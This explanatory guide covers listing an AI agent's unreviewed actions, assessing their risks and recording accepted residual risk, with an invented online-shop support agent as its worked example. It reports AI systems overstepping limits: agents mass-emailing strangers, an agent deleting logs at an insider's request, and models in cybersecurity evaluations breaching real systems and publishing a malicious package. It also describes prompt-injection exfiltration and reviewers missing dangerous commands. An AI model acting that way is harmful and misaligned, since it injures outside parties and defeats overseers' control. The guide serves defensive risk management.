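# Listing what a deployed AI system can do without human review, and recording the risks accepted before release

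## What an autonomous action and an accepted risk are

Before an organisation releases an AI feature, it can list everything the feature may do without a person checking it, judge the risk of each action, and record which risks it accepts and who made that decision. Most of these practices are old. Security teams have long kept lists of who may do what in a computer system, and the US military has for decades required officials to accept the risks that remain in a piece of equipment. With AI, the program can take steps that nobody wrote in advance. An automatic out-of-office reply sends a fixed text under a fixed condition, and whoever set it up could list its actions in one line. By contrast, an assistant built on a language model reads the incoming message, chooses a response and words it afresh each time.

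### How a model comes to act

A language model on its own only produces text. It affects the outside world through tools, which are functions, programs or services that a developer has connected to it. *How tool use works*, a technical guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one takes. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments. A request to send an email, for example, might include a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary software receives the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which may then make another request. An AI agent is a system that runs this loop to pursue a goal, with the model choosing the steps.

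The natural place for an approval checkpoint is between a tool request and its execution, when the developer's code can run the request at once, reject it, or hold it until a person approves it. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and a call to one of these usually reaches the customer's software only after it has finished. The customer can leave such a tool switched off, but normally cannot intervene during a call.

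To change anything in an outside service, the software also needs a credential, a digital key that determines what the holder may do there. Credentials often allow more than the feature using them needs. Gmail, for example, has no permission for writing drafts alone. The narrowest one that covers drafts is "Manage drafts and send emails". A developer who wants an assistant that only writes drafts must therefore prevent it from sending mail some other way, such as by never connecting a tool that sends.

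### An assistant that drafts and an assistant that sends

Gmail's "Help me write" button drafts emails for the user. Google says it can add details such as flight times from the user's other emails and files. The user then edits the draft and decides whether to send it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with five other cyber security agencies, distinguishes generative AI, which makes content for people to use or act on, from agentic AI, which can act with no person in between. When the system only drafts, someone has a chance to notice a mistake before the email goes out.

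Claude's Gmail connection gained the ability to send email without human review in stages. Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, an early help page, said the feature could not create or modify emails. By the time of O'Callaghan's *Claude Gmail integration*, a guide on the blog of the email assistant Fyxer, Claude could save a draft but the user had to send it. O'Callaghan also noticed that Google's consent screen already mentioned permission to send, which the product did not yet use. After Anthropic enabled sending, TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported many worried replies from users and Anthropic's clarification that Claude asks for approval by default. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, says that in "Auto mode" Claude can send an email without asking unless an automated check flags it as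 risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions".

So a product can keep its name and place on the screen while what it does changes completely. The term *autonomous action* describes this change. It means an action that has an effect outside the model and takes place before anyone has reviewed that particular action.

People tend to overlook the words "that particular action." Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* describes a user who asks for a draft, learns exactly what it contains, and then either sends it from Gmail or tells Claude to send it. The user has reviewed the email in both cases. If a user in Auto mode types "reply to Alex", the email goes out without the user seeing it. Sending that email is an autonomous action even though the user asked for it, because asking for a result doesn't involve checking the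 step that produces it.

The definition also covers small actions. Saving a draft, for example, changes the mailbox before anyone has reviewed the change, so it belongs on the list even though it will usually be harmless.

### Action space and autonomy

A system's action space is the full set of actions it is technically able to take, whether or not anyone intended them. Its autonomy is how far it decides when and how to take those actions. People tend to confuse the two when they talk about "autonomous AI". Tools and credentials determine the action space, while instructions and human involvement mostly determine the autonomy.

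The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), illustrates the difference between action space and autonomy with a software engineering agent. One version can search and read any file as it sees fit to diagnose a fault but cannot change anything, so it has a small action space and a fair amount of autonomy. Another can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or under a fixed procedure, so it has a larger action space and less autonomy. An agent that browses, writes code and deploys it on its own has a lot of both.

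In the January 2026 version, IMDA defined action space as what an agent is "permitted" to do; the May version changed this to what it "can" do. The May wording is better for making a list, since a forgotten permission works just as well as an intended one. The May version also narrowed autonomy from deciding "when and how" to act to deciding only how. Dropping "when" seems a loss, because an assistant that starts whenever a new message arrives can act at three in the morning with nobody in the conversation.

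A public experiment in December 2025 shows what happens when AI agents have broad access and a goal that leaves much to interpretation. AI Village, which Gizmodo identifies as a project of the non-profit Sage, gives agents computers and open-ended goals. The goal for Christmas Day, as the programmer Simon Willison found, was "Do random acts of kindness". According to emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, the agents had a Google Workspace account and chose to use email without being told to. According to the project's own account, which the Linux news site It's FOSS quotes, they sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers before complaints led them to change course. Sage could have prevented this by withholding the email account or by setting a more specific goal, but only withholding the account would have made the emails impossible.

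A system with little autonomy can still take autonomous actions. An agent that follows a rigid script to email payment reminders every Monday has almost no discretion, but every reminder that nobody reviews before it is sent is an autonomous action. An agent that plans freely but must stop for approval before each call takes no autonomous actions. The inventory therefore has to record review for each action, because a single label for the whole system, such as "semi-autonomous", gives little information about any one action.

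### Hazards, controls and the risk that remains

Suppose a sales team wants an assistant to answer routine questions from clients. One user in TechRadar's report feared this use because the model might reveal the user's own costs or another client's intellectual property. A hazard is a condition or behaviour that could lead to harm. One hazard here is that the assistant can both read internal pricing discussions and write to outsiders. A second is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions contained in an email from a client or someone posing as one.

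A control is a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, or helps to detect it. The team could block the assistant from the pricing folder, restrict it to known recipients, or have a salesperson approve each message. None of these is perfect. For example, a tired salesperson may approve a bad message, and pricing details may turn up in a thread outside the folder. The risk that remains after the controls is the residual risk, and IMDA says plainly that there will always be some. It becomes an accepted risk only when a named person with the authority to do so makes a recorded decision to bear it.

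This vocabulary comes largely from engineering. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety*, an older edition of the US military's safety standard, required the "appropriate authority" to receive a report of each system's residual risk and to accept that risk. According to conference slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, the next edition, 882E, dropped the phrase "residual risk" because department policy now stated when somebody had to accept a risk. The new edition instead distinguishes three kinds of risk: the initial risk, which is the first assessment and a fixed baseline; the target risk, which the programme hopes to reach; and the "event risk", which applies to a specified hardware and software configuration during a particular test or fielding.

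Guidance on AI still uses the older term, but the military's reason for changing it also applies to AI. Someone who accepts the risk of an email assistant accepts it for one model, one set of tools and one group of users. The risk level the team expects to reach next quarter is not the level clients face today.

Acceptance is one of four things an organisation can do about a risk it knows of. It can avoid the risk by removing the activity; without a sending tool, the assistant cannot send the price list to a client. It can reduce the risk with controls, as above, or transfer part of it through insurance or a contract under which the vendor pays for certain failures. It can also accept the risk that is left. The military standard puts avoiding a risk before reducing it. ANSI's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* summarises the approach as eliminating hazards where possible and minimising the risk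 where not. Transfer can make someone else pay for a leak, but the client still has the price list, and IMDA holds that an organisation deploying an agent remains accountable for what the agent does.

An unnoticed risk belongs to none of the four. From outside it looks the same as an accepted risk, since in both cases the assistant sends email and nobody checks it. But when a risk has been accepted, someone in the organisation can explain what could go wrong, which controls were supposed to help and why the remaining risk seemed tolerable. The only trace of an unnoticed risk, if there is any, is a setting that allows the action. On Claude's team plans, for example, Anthropic lets an account owner decide whether members may let Claude send email without asking them each time. An owner who allows this has accepted a risk, in the sense used here, only if they also had the authority to bear the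 consequences and wrote those consequences down.

### The chain from list to re-check

The process has seven steps. Job titles vary widely between organisations, so the last column shows only a usual arrangement.

| Step | Work | What it hands on | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Write down each action the system can take, with its tool and credential | An action inventory | Product team |
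| Classify | Mark whether a person reviews the action first and whether anyone can undo it | An inventory that shows which actions are autonomous | Product team with security |
| Assess | Find the hazards of each action; judge likelihood and severity | Entries in a risk register | Security or risk specialists, with the product team |
| Reduce | Remove powers, add controls, test them | A residual risk for each entry | Product team builds, security tests |
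| Accept or refuse | Decide whether to bear each residual risk | A signed acceptance, or a refusal that sends the action back | Risk owner asks, accepting authority decides |
| Approve release | Confirm that every residual risk has a decision and every promised control works | Go-live approval, perhaps with conditions | Senior manager or release board |
| Re-check | Compare the running system with the record after changes and incidents | New or altered entries, which start again at the top | Risk owner, with product and security teams |

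The risk register is the record of identified risks, their assessments, controls, owners and status. A risk owner manages one of those risks from day to day, which includes knowing its controls, monitoring whether they work and reporting when they don't. The accepting authority is whoever may accept a risk of that severity. For a minor risk, the owner and the accepting authority may be the same person. Under the US defence rules quoted in a presentation from NDIA (2014), a programme manager can accept the programme's low and medium risks, while more senior officials decide whether to accept serious and high ones. The risk must be accepted before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

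Accepting a risk and approving a release are separate decisions, though both may be made in one meeting. Accepting a risk concerns a single danger, such as a client receiving another client's prices, while approving a release concerns the whole system. An approver can refuse a release even when every risk on the register has been signed off, for instance because the support team is not ready or the test results are too limited.

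A later step can also require repeating an earlier one. A new control calls for a new assessment, since an approval step may reduce the number of bad emails but leave urgent ones waiting for a reply. The military standard, in the passage reproduced by the defence acquisition site AcqNotes, also requires a known risk to be accepted again if accident reports or user feedback after release show that it is higher or lower than people had thought.

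### Why a list of AI systems is not a list of actions

Many organisations starting on the first step will already have a register of the AI systems they use, which is a reasonable place to begin, but its entries are too broad. "Claude, connected to Gmail" would be one line in such a register, yet Anthropic's *Gmail*, the directory page for that connector, names 24 separate tools. Six of them only read or search. The other 18 change something, including three that send mail (one each for new messages, replies and forwarding).

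The 18 tools are not equally serious, and their names give only a rough idea of the differences. Creating a label is trivial. Moving a thread to the trash is more serious, and creating a filter is more serious still, because Gmail keeps applying the filter to new mail after the conversation with the model has ended. Even a single tool can perform very different actions. The tool that sends a message can send a lunch invitation to a colleague or a price offer to a customer, depending on the arguments the model fills in.

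The family of connectors that includes Gmail also lets Claude delete calendar events and share files from Google Drive, according to Anthropic's help page, so the register's one line may cover several dozen distinct actions. Anthropic also cautions that it does not control which tools connector developers offer and cannot verify that those tools won't change.

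## Building the inventory of actions

No single document in an organisation lists everything an AI agent can do. Developers know which tools they meant to connect, administrators know which permissions they granted, and logs record what the agent did recently. Whoever builds the action inventory has to collect all of this information and find out why parts of it conflict.

A hypothetical online shop has an AI support agent that talks to customers in a chat window. The agent can read orders, refund up to 100 dollars, change delivery addresses, email customers and close support tickets. It can take more actions than these five, which are the ones the shop's managers would list.

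### Tool definitions and their hints

The tool definitions are the natural place to start, because they are the list the model receives. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. In MCP, a server program offers the tools, each with a written description, and a client application makes them available to the model.

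The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains four yes-or-no hints that developers can also attach to a tool. The read-only hint means the tool changes nothing. If the tool does change something, the destructive hint means it may destroy what was there instead of only adding to it. The idempotent hint means a client can safely repeat the same call, and the open-world hint means the tool deals with outside parties. When a developer leaves the hints out, the client should assume the worst on all four. The idempotent hint matters for the shop's refund tool because the customer may get the money twice if the payment provider answers too slowly and the agent tries again.

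The standard does not ensure that the hints are accurate. A server can declare a tool read-only even if it deletes files, so clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they trust the server. The shop can trust tools it wrote itself, but it should still check whether someone chose the hint values deliberately.

MCP tools often lack annotations. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 tools and found annotations on only 325. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026. In that census, 65.8% of tools had a value for the destructive hint, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. The hint applied to just 12.9% of all tools, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. A single publisher's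 tools also strongly affect these figures. The researchers called none of the tools, so the census can't show how many of the others are destructive.

Even an accurate hint can mislead someone building an inventory. The shop's developer could truthfully mark the email tool as non-destructive, because sending an email adds a message and destroys nothing, but nobody can take the message back. The same is true of a refund. "Destructive" and "irreversible" are different properties, so the inventory needs a separate field for whether anyone can undo an action.

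The written descriptions have a similar weakness. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) covers tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and points out that this can happen without an attacker. A developer might, for example, extend a function and forget to update its description. The model then relies on the outdated description when it picks tools, and anyone who copies that description into an inventory copies the error too.

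### What the credentials allow

The shop's key for the payment provider may well allow more than the agent needs, such as refunds of any size, just as the Gmail permission covers both drafting and sending. In that case, only the shop's own code enforces the 100-dollar limit, and a bug in that code, or another program with the same key, could refund a thousand dollars. The tool definitions would not show this, and the permissions alone would not show that there is a limit.

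The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give an example of an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. An agent can do this without a tool named "delete logs", so someone listing its actions would find this one only by checking its permissions.

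Exporting the current permissions from each service is safer than copying them from a design document. In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent, and an attacker who later compromises a minor tool gains all of the agent's permissions. A list of permissions also doesn't cover every action, because some actions, such as filling in a public form on somebody else's website, need no credential from the organisation.

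### Code and schedules

Reading the code can turn up tools that are missing from everyone's list, but automatic scans can miss many of them. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) reports a check of a program that extracts MCP tools from source code. Two people went through 40 software projects, drawn at random from 1,000, and listed every tool they could find, 1,519 in total, of which 319 were destructive. The program had found 188 of those 319 and flagged only 54 as destructive. It often failed on tools that no line of code spelled out individually, because developers had registered them through a framework's wrappers or generated them from tables.

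The check counted every tool that either person had listed. A team could do the same with its own code by having two people list the actions separately and keeping every action on either list. The two people won't always agree on which actions matter. In the same work, people checked the labels of 60 tools, and all five disputes over whether an action was destructive concerned actions they judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

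A list taken from code alone can also include actions the agent can't currently take. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) records 19 reported problems in which a tool existed in the code but clients could not find or use it properly. These actions are worth keeping in the list, marked as inactive, because a bug fix may enable them.

Code and configuration files also show what starts an agent. Suppose the shop runs a nightly job that has the agent close any ticket whose customer has not replied for seven days. The job uses the same tool as an ordinary closure, so it adds nothing to the list of tools. But no customer is in the chat when it runs, and a mistake can affect hundreds of tickets at once. Incoming emails and messages from other programs can also start an agent.

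### Outside services and sub-agents

The shop can read an outside service's documentation and contract, and can ask for the provider's own record of what happened, but it usually can't read the code. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors. The agent's log might then contain little more than the outgoing request. Some tools also load new software packages while they run. For these reasons, the agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, which the organisation checks regularly. An entry that says only "courier booking service" is too vague if the courier can add features later.

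Some agents can also start other agents to handle part of a task. These sub-agents are easy to overlook because the operator may see only the main agent and its final answer. If the shop's agent hands difficult complaints to a sub-agent with the same credentials, the sub-agent can take every action on the list, and the limits on the main agent may not apply to it. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own identity, keeping a register of agents, regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent or key that is not in it.

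### Logs of test runs

Logs show what the tool definitions can't: which inputs the model fills in and in what order it combines its tools. The shop might learn from a test run that the agent reads ten orders to find one, or sends an email after every step.

But a system may still be able to take an action that doesn't appear in its logs. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent may act differently in response to prompts that look identical, so a rare action may not turn up in a thousand test conversations. Logs can also be wrong about what happened. A guide from Rasa, a company that makes software for building AI assistants, advises reviewers to check the resulting record in the target system as well as the agent's account of it. For example, if the agent reports that it has changed the address on an order, a reviewer should open the order to confirm the change.

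### One tool name, several actions

The same guide tells reviewers to look for actions "hidden behind a broad tool name such as 'update_customer.'" Suppose the shop's agent changes delivery addresses through a tool with that name. The tool can also change the customer's email address, phone number and marketing preferences. The managers only wanted the agent to redirect parcels. But password resets usually go to the email address on the account, so an impostor who persuades the agent to change that address could take over the account.

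To list the actions such a tool allows, the team can go through its inputs one at a time and ask what changes when the agent fills in each one. An input needs its own row if it leads to a different kind of harm, reaches a different system or is harder to undo. Different street names, for example, can share a row. Once the actions are listed, the simplest fix is often to replace the tool. The shop could build one that accepts only an order number and a delivery address, which would remove three of the four actions.

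A general list of action types can help a team notice what it has left out. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses eleven types: reading files, writing files, deleting files, shell commands (text commands to the operating system), network requests, running code, database queries, calls to other programs' interfaces, access to credentials, changes to system settings, and "unknown". The inventory still needs a description of each action's effect, because these types describe only the technical means. A refund and an apology email, for example, would probably both count as calls to another program's interface. If the team has written nothing under a type such as access to credentials, it can check whether the agent has no such access or whether nobody looked.

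Side effects take more work to find. After a refund in the invented shop, the payment provider emails a receipt, the accounting system records the loss overnight, and another program deducts the customer's loyalty points. A tester can trace these effects by refunding a test order, noting the time, and checking every connected system for changes straight away and again the next day. Someone should also search the code for every program that reacts to a refund. Both steps are needed because the test will miss effects that occur only under special conditions, such as a courier's fee for redirecting a parcel abroad, and the code search will miss whatever the payment provider does on its own side.

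### What an entry records

The *effect* field should describe what the action does, including its side effects, in words a manager can judge. "Money goes back to the customer's card" is better than a function name. The *target system* and the *credential* belong in separate fields because several actions may depend on one credential, and anyone who revokes it in an emergency needs to know what else will stop.

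For *limits*, the entry should name the quantity being limited, the period or object the limit applies to, and the place where software enforces it. If the shop's limit were 100 dollars per refund, the agent could still pay out 300 dollars on one order by issuing three refunds. Trading firms have the same problem when an algorithm splits a large order into small ones. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, says that checking only the small orders is not enough and that firms should also apply the limits to the original order and the running total.

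The *reversibility* field usually needs more than a yes or no. For example, staff can correct a delivery address until the parcel leaves the warehouse, but after that they need the courier's help. The *trigger* is whatever starts the action, such as a customer's message or a schedule. The *reviewer* is the person who sees the particular action before it takes effect, or "none" if the action is autonomous. The *owner* is responsible for the entry's accuracy. The *version* identifies the model, instructions and tools that the team examined, since a new release of any of them may make the entry inaccurate.

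Rasa's guide also recommends writing "unknown" when evidence is missing and holding the action back until someone finds the answer. This is useful because readers tend to assume that an empty field means there is no problem.

The inventory for the invented shop's agent might look like this. Nobody reviews these actions in advance, so the reviewer is "none" in every row, and all rows apply to the same release of the agent.

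| Action and effect | Target system and credential | Limits | Can staff undo it? | Trigger | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an order; the customer's name, address and purchases enter the chat | Order database; read-only key | Orders of the signed-in customer | Nothing to undo, but nobody can take back details shown to the wrong person | Customer's message | Orders manager |
| Refund an order; money goes to the customer's card, the provider emails a receipt, loyalty points drop | Payment provider; key that allows refunds of any size | 100 dollars in total per order, enforced in the refund tool | Only if the customer agrees to pay again | Customer's message | Payments manager |
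| Change a delivery address; the warehouse prints a new label | Order database; key that can edit orders | Orders still in the warehouse | Yes, until dispatch | Customer's message | Orders manager |
| Email a customer | Mail service; key that can only send | The address on the account; three emails a day per ticket | No | Customer's message, or another action in this table | Support manager |
| Close a ticket after a chat; the customer receives a survey | Support desk; the agent's own account | Tickets the agent handled | Yes, though the survey has gone out | The model concludes that the problem is solved | Support manager |
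| Close an unanswered ticket; the customer receives a survey | Support desk; the agent's own account | Seven days without a reply; 200 tickets a night | Yes, though the surveys have gone out | Nightly schedule | Support manager |

The managers listed five actions, but the table has six rows, and it would have had nine if the shop had kept the broad customer tool. The refund row also shows a weakness, because its credential permits far more than the limit suggests.

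Some risks come from a combination of rows. The Model Context Protocol blog describes Willison's idea that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. The shop's agent meets all three conditions. Reading orders seems harmless on its own, but a customer's message could contain instructions to look up an order and email the details elsewhere. To prevent this, the table limits both the orders the agent can read and the people it can email. If the shop later relaxed the limit on recipients, it would also have to review the row for reading orders.

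### Comparing tools, permissions and calls

A team can check whether its inventory is complete by comparing the tools it has declared, the permissions it has granted and the calls it has observed. These three lists should match, and each kind of mismatch suggests a different problem.

| Mismatch | Likely meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A permission that no declared tool uses | The permission is too broad, or a former feature needed it | Remove it, or list what it allows |
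| A declared tool without a matching permission | The tool doesn't work, or it uses a credential that nobody has listed | Call it in a test, and if it works, find the credential |
| An observed call that matches no declared tool | A forgotten code path, a sub-agent, or somebody else using the key | Suspend the credential until someone can explain the call |
| A tool with permission but no observed calls | The agent doesn't need it, or the tests never reached it | Test it deliberately or disconnect it |
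| A change in the target system without a logged call | A side effect, or an action outside the monitored part of the system | Trace it and add it to the inventory |

The team can find the last mismatch only by checking records that somebody else keeps. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to reconcile their own logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and other partners, in real time where the partners supply the information in real time. The shop could compare its agent's log with the payment provider's list of refunds each morning. If the provider has 41 refunds under the agent's key and the log has 40, the inventory or the log is wrong.

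The three lists can match perfectly and still be incomplete. If a team forgets an entire server, its tools, permissions and logs will all be missing, and comparing the lists won't reveal the gap.

The limits need their own tests. Rasa recommends asking for one allowed case and one denied case for every action, with the inputs and software version recorded so that another reviewer can repeat the check. For the refund row, the tester would request a refund of 100 dollars and then one of 101. The denied case passes only if no money moved, and a refusal in the chat is not evidence of that.

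### The 2026 Anthropic incidents

An inventory also rests on claims about what a system *cannot* do, and people rarely test those. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes what happened when one such claim was wrong. Anthropic was testing how well its models could attack computers, using fictional scenarios in which the model had to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, the partner's test environment was connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

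In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

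"No internet access" was a claim about what the system could do, and everyone involved relied on it without checking. Anthropic wrote that carefully validating all internet paths beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

The investigation then ran into a similar problem. The July review covered about 141,000 test runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have had internet access. In September, Anthropic explained that this review had missed a set of runs that also had access, including one with a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no further case as severe. The second search was more reliable because it looked for signs of access in all of these transcripts, while the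 first depended on knowing which runs could have had access.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated, and that they were reckless in pursuit of the task. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The list and the models may both have failed, but the models' failure matters more to someone building an inventory, because it means they can't rely on the model to notice that an entry is wrong.

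Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners to verify the environment's isolation before every evaluation and to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The shop could similarly test a sentence such as "the agent can only email customers" by trying to make the agent email somebody else, and repeat the test after each change to the mail service.

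### How trading firms keep their lists

Algorithmic trading is a closer precedent for a list of actions than the inventories of AI uses that governments publish, because trading programs have long placed orders faster than anyone could check them. In statement SS5/18, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2018) expects the banks and large investment firms it supervises to keep "a single and comprehensive inventory of algorithms" if they trade by algorithm. For each algorithm, the firm records an owner, a unique identifier, the dates of approval and retirement, the scope of the approval (which regions, instruments and trading desks it covers) and any restrictions. Staff who did not develop the algorithms review the inventory at least once a year.

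The PRA also expects an inventory of controls. Each entry records the risk the control addresses, whether it only raises an alert or changes the trading, which other controls it depends on, its current setting, and who has the authority to change that setting. AI teams could usefully do the same. The shop's table lists the refund limit as 100 dollars but not who may raise it to 1,000. If any developer can do so with a small edit, the limit is weaker than it looks.

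A trading firm would probably need an inventory to comply with the EU regulation, although the rules for such firms never use the word. A person designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must be able to determine what each material change to the software was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. Before deployment, the firm sets limits, including on the price, value and number of orders. It reviews all of its algorithms once a year.

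The regulation also requires a kill function, the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. To do this, the firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent. An AI agent needs the same kind of traceability. If the shop's agent shared a mail key with the order system, cutting off the agent would also stop every dispatch notice, so the person on duty might hesitate to do it. The PRA adds that restarting must require manual intervention, that the firm must decide in advance what happens to orders already placed, and that it should periodically test how quickly the switch works. A kill function cannot reverse trades that have already gone through, and switching off the shop's agent would not recall emails it had already sent.

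It is also hard to decide how finely to divide a list of trading strategies. ESMA warns that, without a common understanding of what a trading strategy is, a firm may treat many instruments and markets as a single strategy, or claim to have thousands of strategies. It says a strategy must produce observable behaviour, and the firm must be able to test it and distinguish it from its other strategies. The same rule would be sensible for agents' actions. An entry such as "handles customer problems" is too broad to test, and a separate entry for each refund amount would add nothing.

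According to ESMA, the rules on algorithmic trading still apply when a trader authorises each order before it goes out, because a program determined the price, timing or quantity. By the same logic, an agent's actions belong in the inventory even when a person approves every one of them. Otherwise they would be missing from the list if somebody switched the approval off.

The precedent has had mixed success. In a 2024 review with national regulators, ESMA found that most firms had built checks on outgoing orders into their trading, but that the ways they implemented and governed these checks were often inconsistent and "not always robust". Trading firms also have an easier task, because an order consists of a few quantities, such as a price, an amount and a time, and a firm can set a maximum for each. The shop can limit how many emails its agent sends and to whom, but it has no comparable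 maximum for what the emails promise. An agent with open-ended tools, such as one that can run any command on a computer, may also take actions that nobody could have listed in the inventory beforehand.

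## Deciding whether a person really reviews an action

Every row of the shop's inventory lists the reviewer as "none." Suppose the payments manager sees this and wants a person involved in refunds. The product team could arrange that in several ways, but most would leave the refund autonomous.

### Ways to involve a person in a refund

A customer reports a broken lamp, and the agent decides on a refund of 60 dollars.

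| Arrangement | What happens | Is the refund autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| A person performs the action | The agent recommends the refund, and an employee enters it in the payment system | No |
| A person approves each action | The refund tool waits until an employee approves 60 dollars for this order | No |
| A person approves a plan | An employee approves "refund the lamp, then email the customer" before the agent starts | Yes, unless the plan names the order and amount and the software allows nothing else |
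| A person approves a class of actions | A manager allows all refunds up to 100 dollars | Yes |
| A person can interrupt | The refund goes out while an employee watches the chats with a stop button | Yes |
| A person sees the log | An employee reads about the refund the next morning | Yes |

Approving each action works only if the employee sees the request that the payment provider will receive. If the model writes the summary in the approval prompt, it may show $60 when the tool request is for $90. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends taking the details shown to the employee from a separate record of the agent's tool requests, and checking again if they change after approval.

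A stop button is useful for a long job, such as closing tickets each night, but a refund may take only a second. The shop could hold every refund for 30 minutes so that someone can cancel it, but any refund that goes out before anyone has looked at it is still autonomous.

A second AI model can also check each request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode like the one for Gmail, in which a model called a classifier replaces most of the approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as the default for several subscription plans. Because the classifier is not a person, every action it lets through is autonomous in the sense used here. Such an action may still be safer than one a person approved without paying attention.

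### How the US military grades software control

The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (Department of Defense, *System Safety*, 2012), sorts software into five control categories by how much it does on its own, and combines these with four levels of severity. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended version as active.

| Control category | Meaning | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
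|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software acts, and nothing can be relied on to step in before harm occurs | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | The software acts, but independent safeguards have time to step in; or it shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the software's command, and there are independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
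| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding harm does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | The software controls nothing relevant to safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The numbers on the right are criticality indices, which set the minimum amount of checking. For index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and also test the software in depth for safety. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), a conference presentation, lists the steps in order: the team identifies a hazard, determines how much control the software has over it, looks up the index, does the required work, and reassesses the risk.

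Engineers usually rate a hazard by its severity and its probability. The Department of Defense doesn't rely on probability for software because the failure rate of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". If thousands of identical valves are in use, engineers can count how many fail each year. Software is mostly specific to one application, so engineers have no comparable history to count. But they can usually tell from the design how bad the result could be and whether anything else could prevent it.

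The matrix determines how much evidence the team needs. The Department of Defense says it is not a risk rating, although it looks like one. If the team skips the work required for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The programme manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

For a critical hazard, software that acts alone gets index 1, while software whose commands somebody must complete can get index 3, where the team doesn't have to analyse the design or the code. If the person completing the commands approves everything without looking, the team has chosen the wrong category and checked too little. Software with a single approver probably wouldn't qualify for category 3 anyway, since the definition also requires independent backups.

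The shop would need to adapt the scale. The standard treats a loss under 100,000 dollars as negligible, so even a fully autonomous 100-dollar refund would need only safety testing. A fault that refunded every order overnight could be a marginal hazard, with index 3. An organisation can set its own levels under the standard if it formally approves them. The tasks need adapting too, because engineers can analyse the refund tool's code but can't work out from a language model's code when it will issue a refund. They would need to focus the analysis on the tool, its key and its limits, and test the model's behaviour.

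### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts, because even a careful reviewer would approve almost all the commands if almost all of them were safe.

A better test is to show people something they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and didn't tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands.

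The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic was also using the results to justify removing the prompts. But the artificial setting can't easily explain why the testers did worse as the session went on, since it stayed the same.

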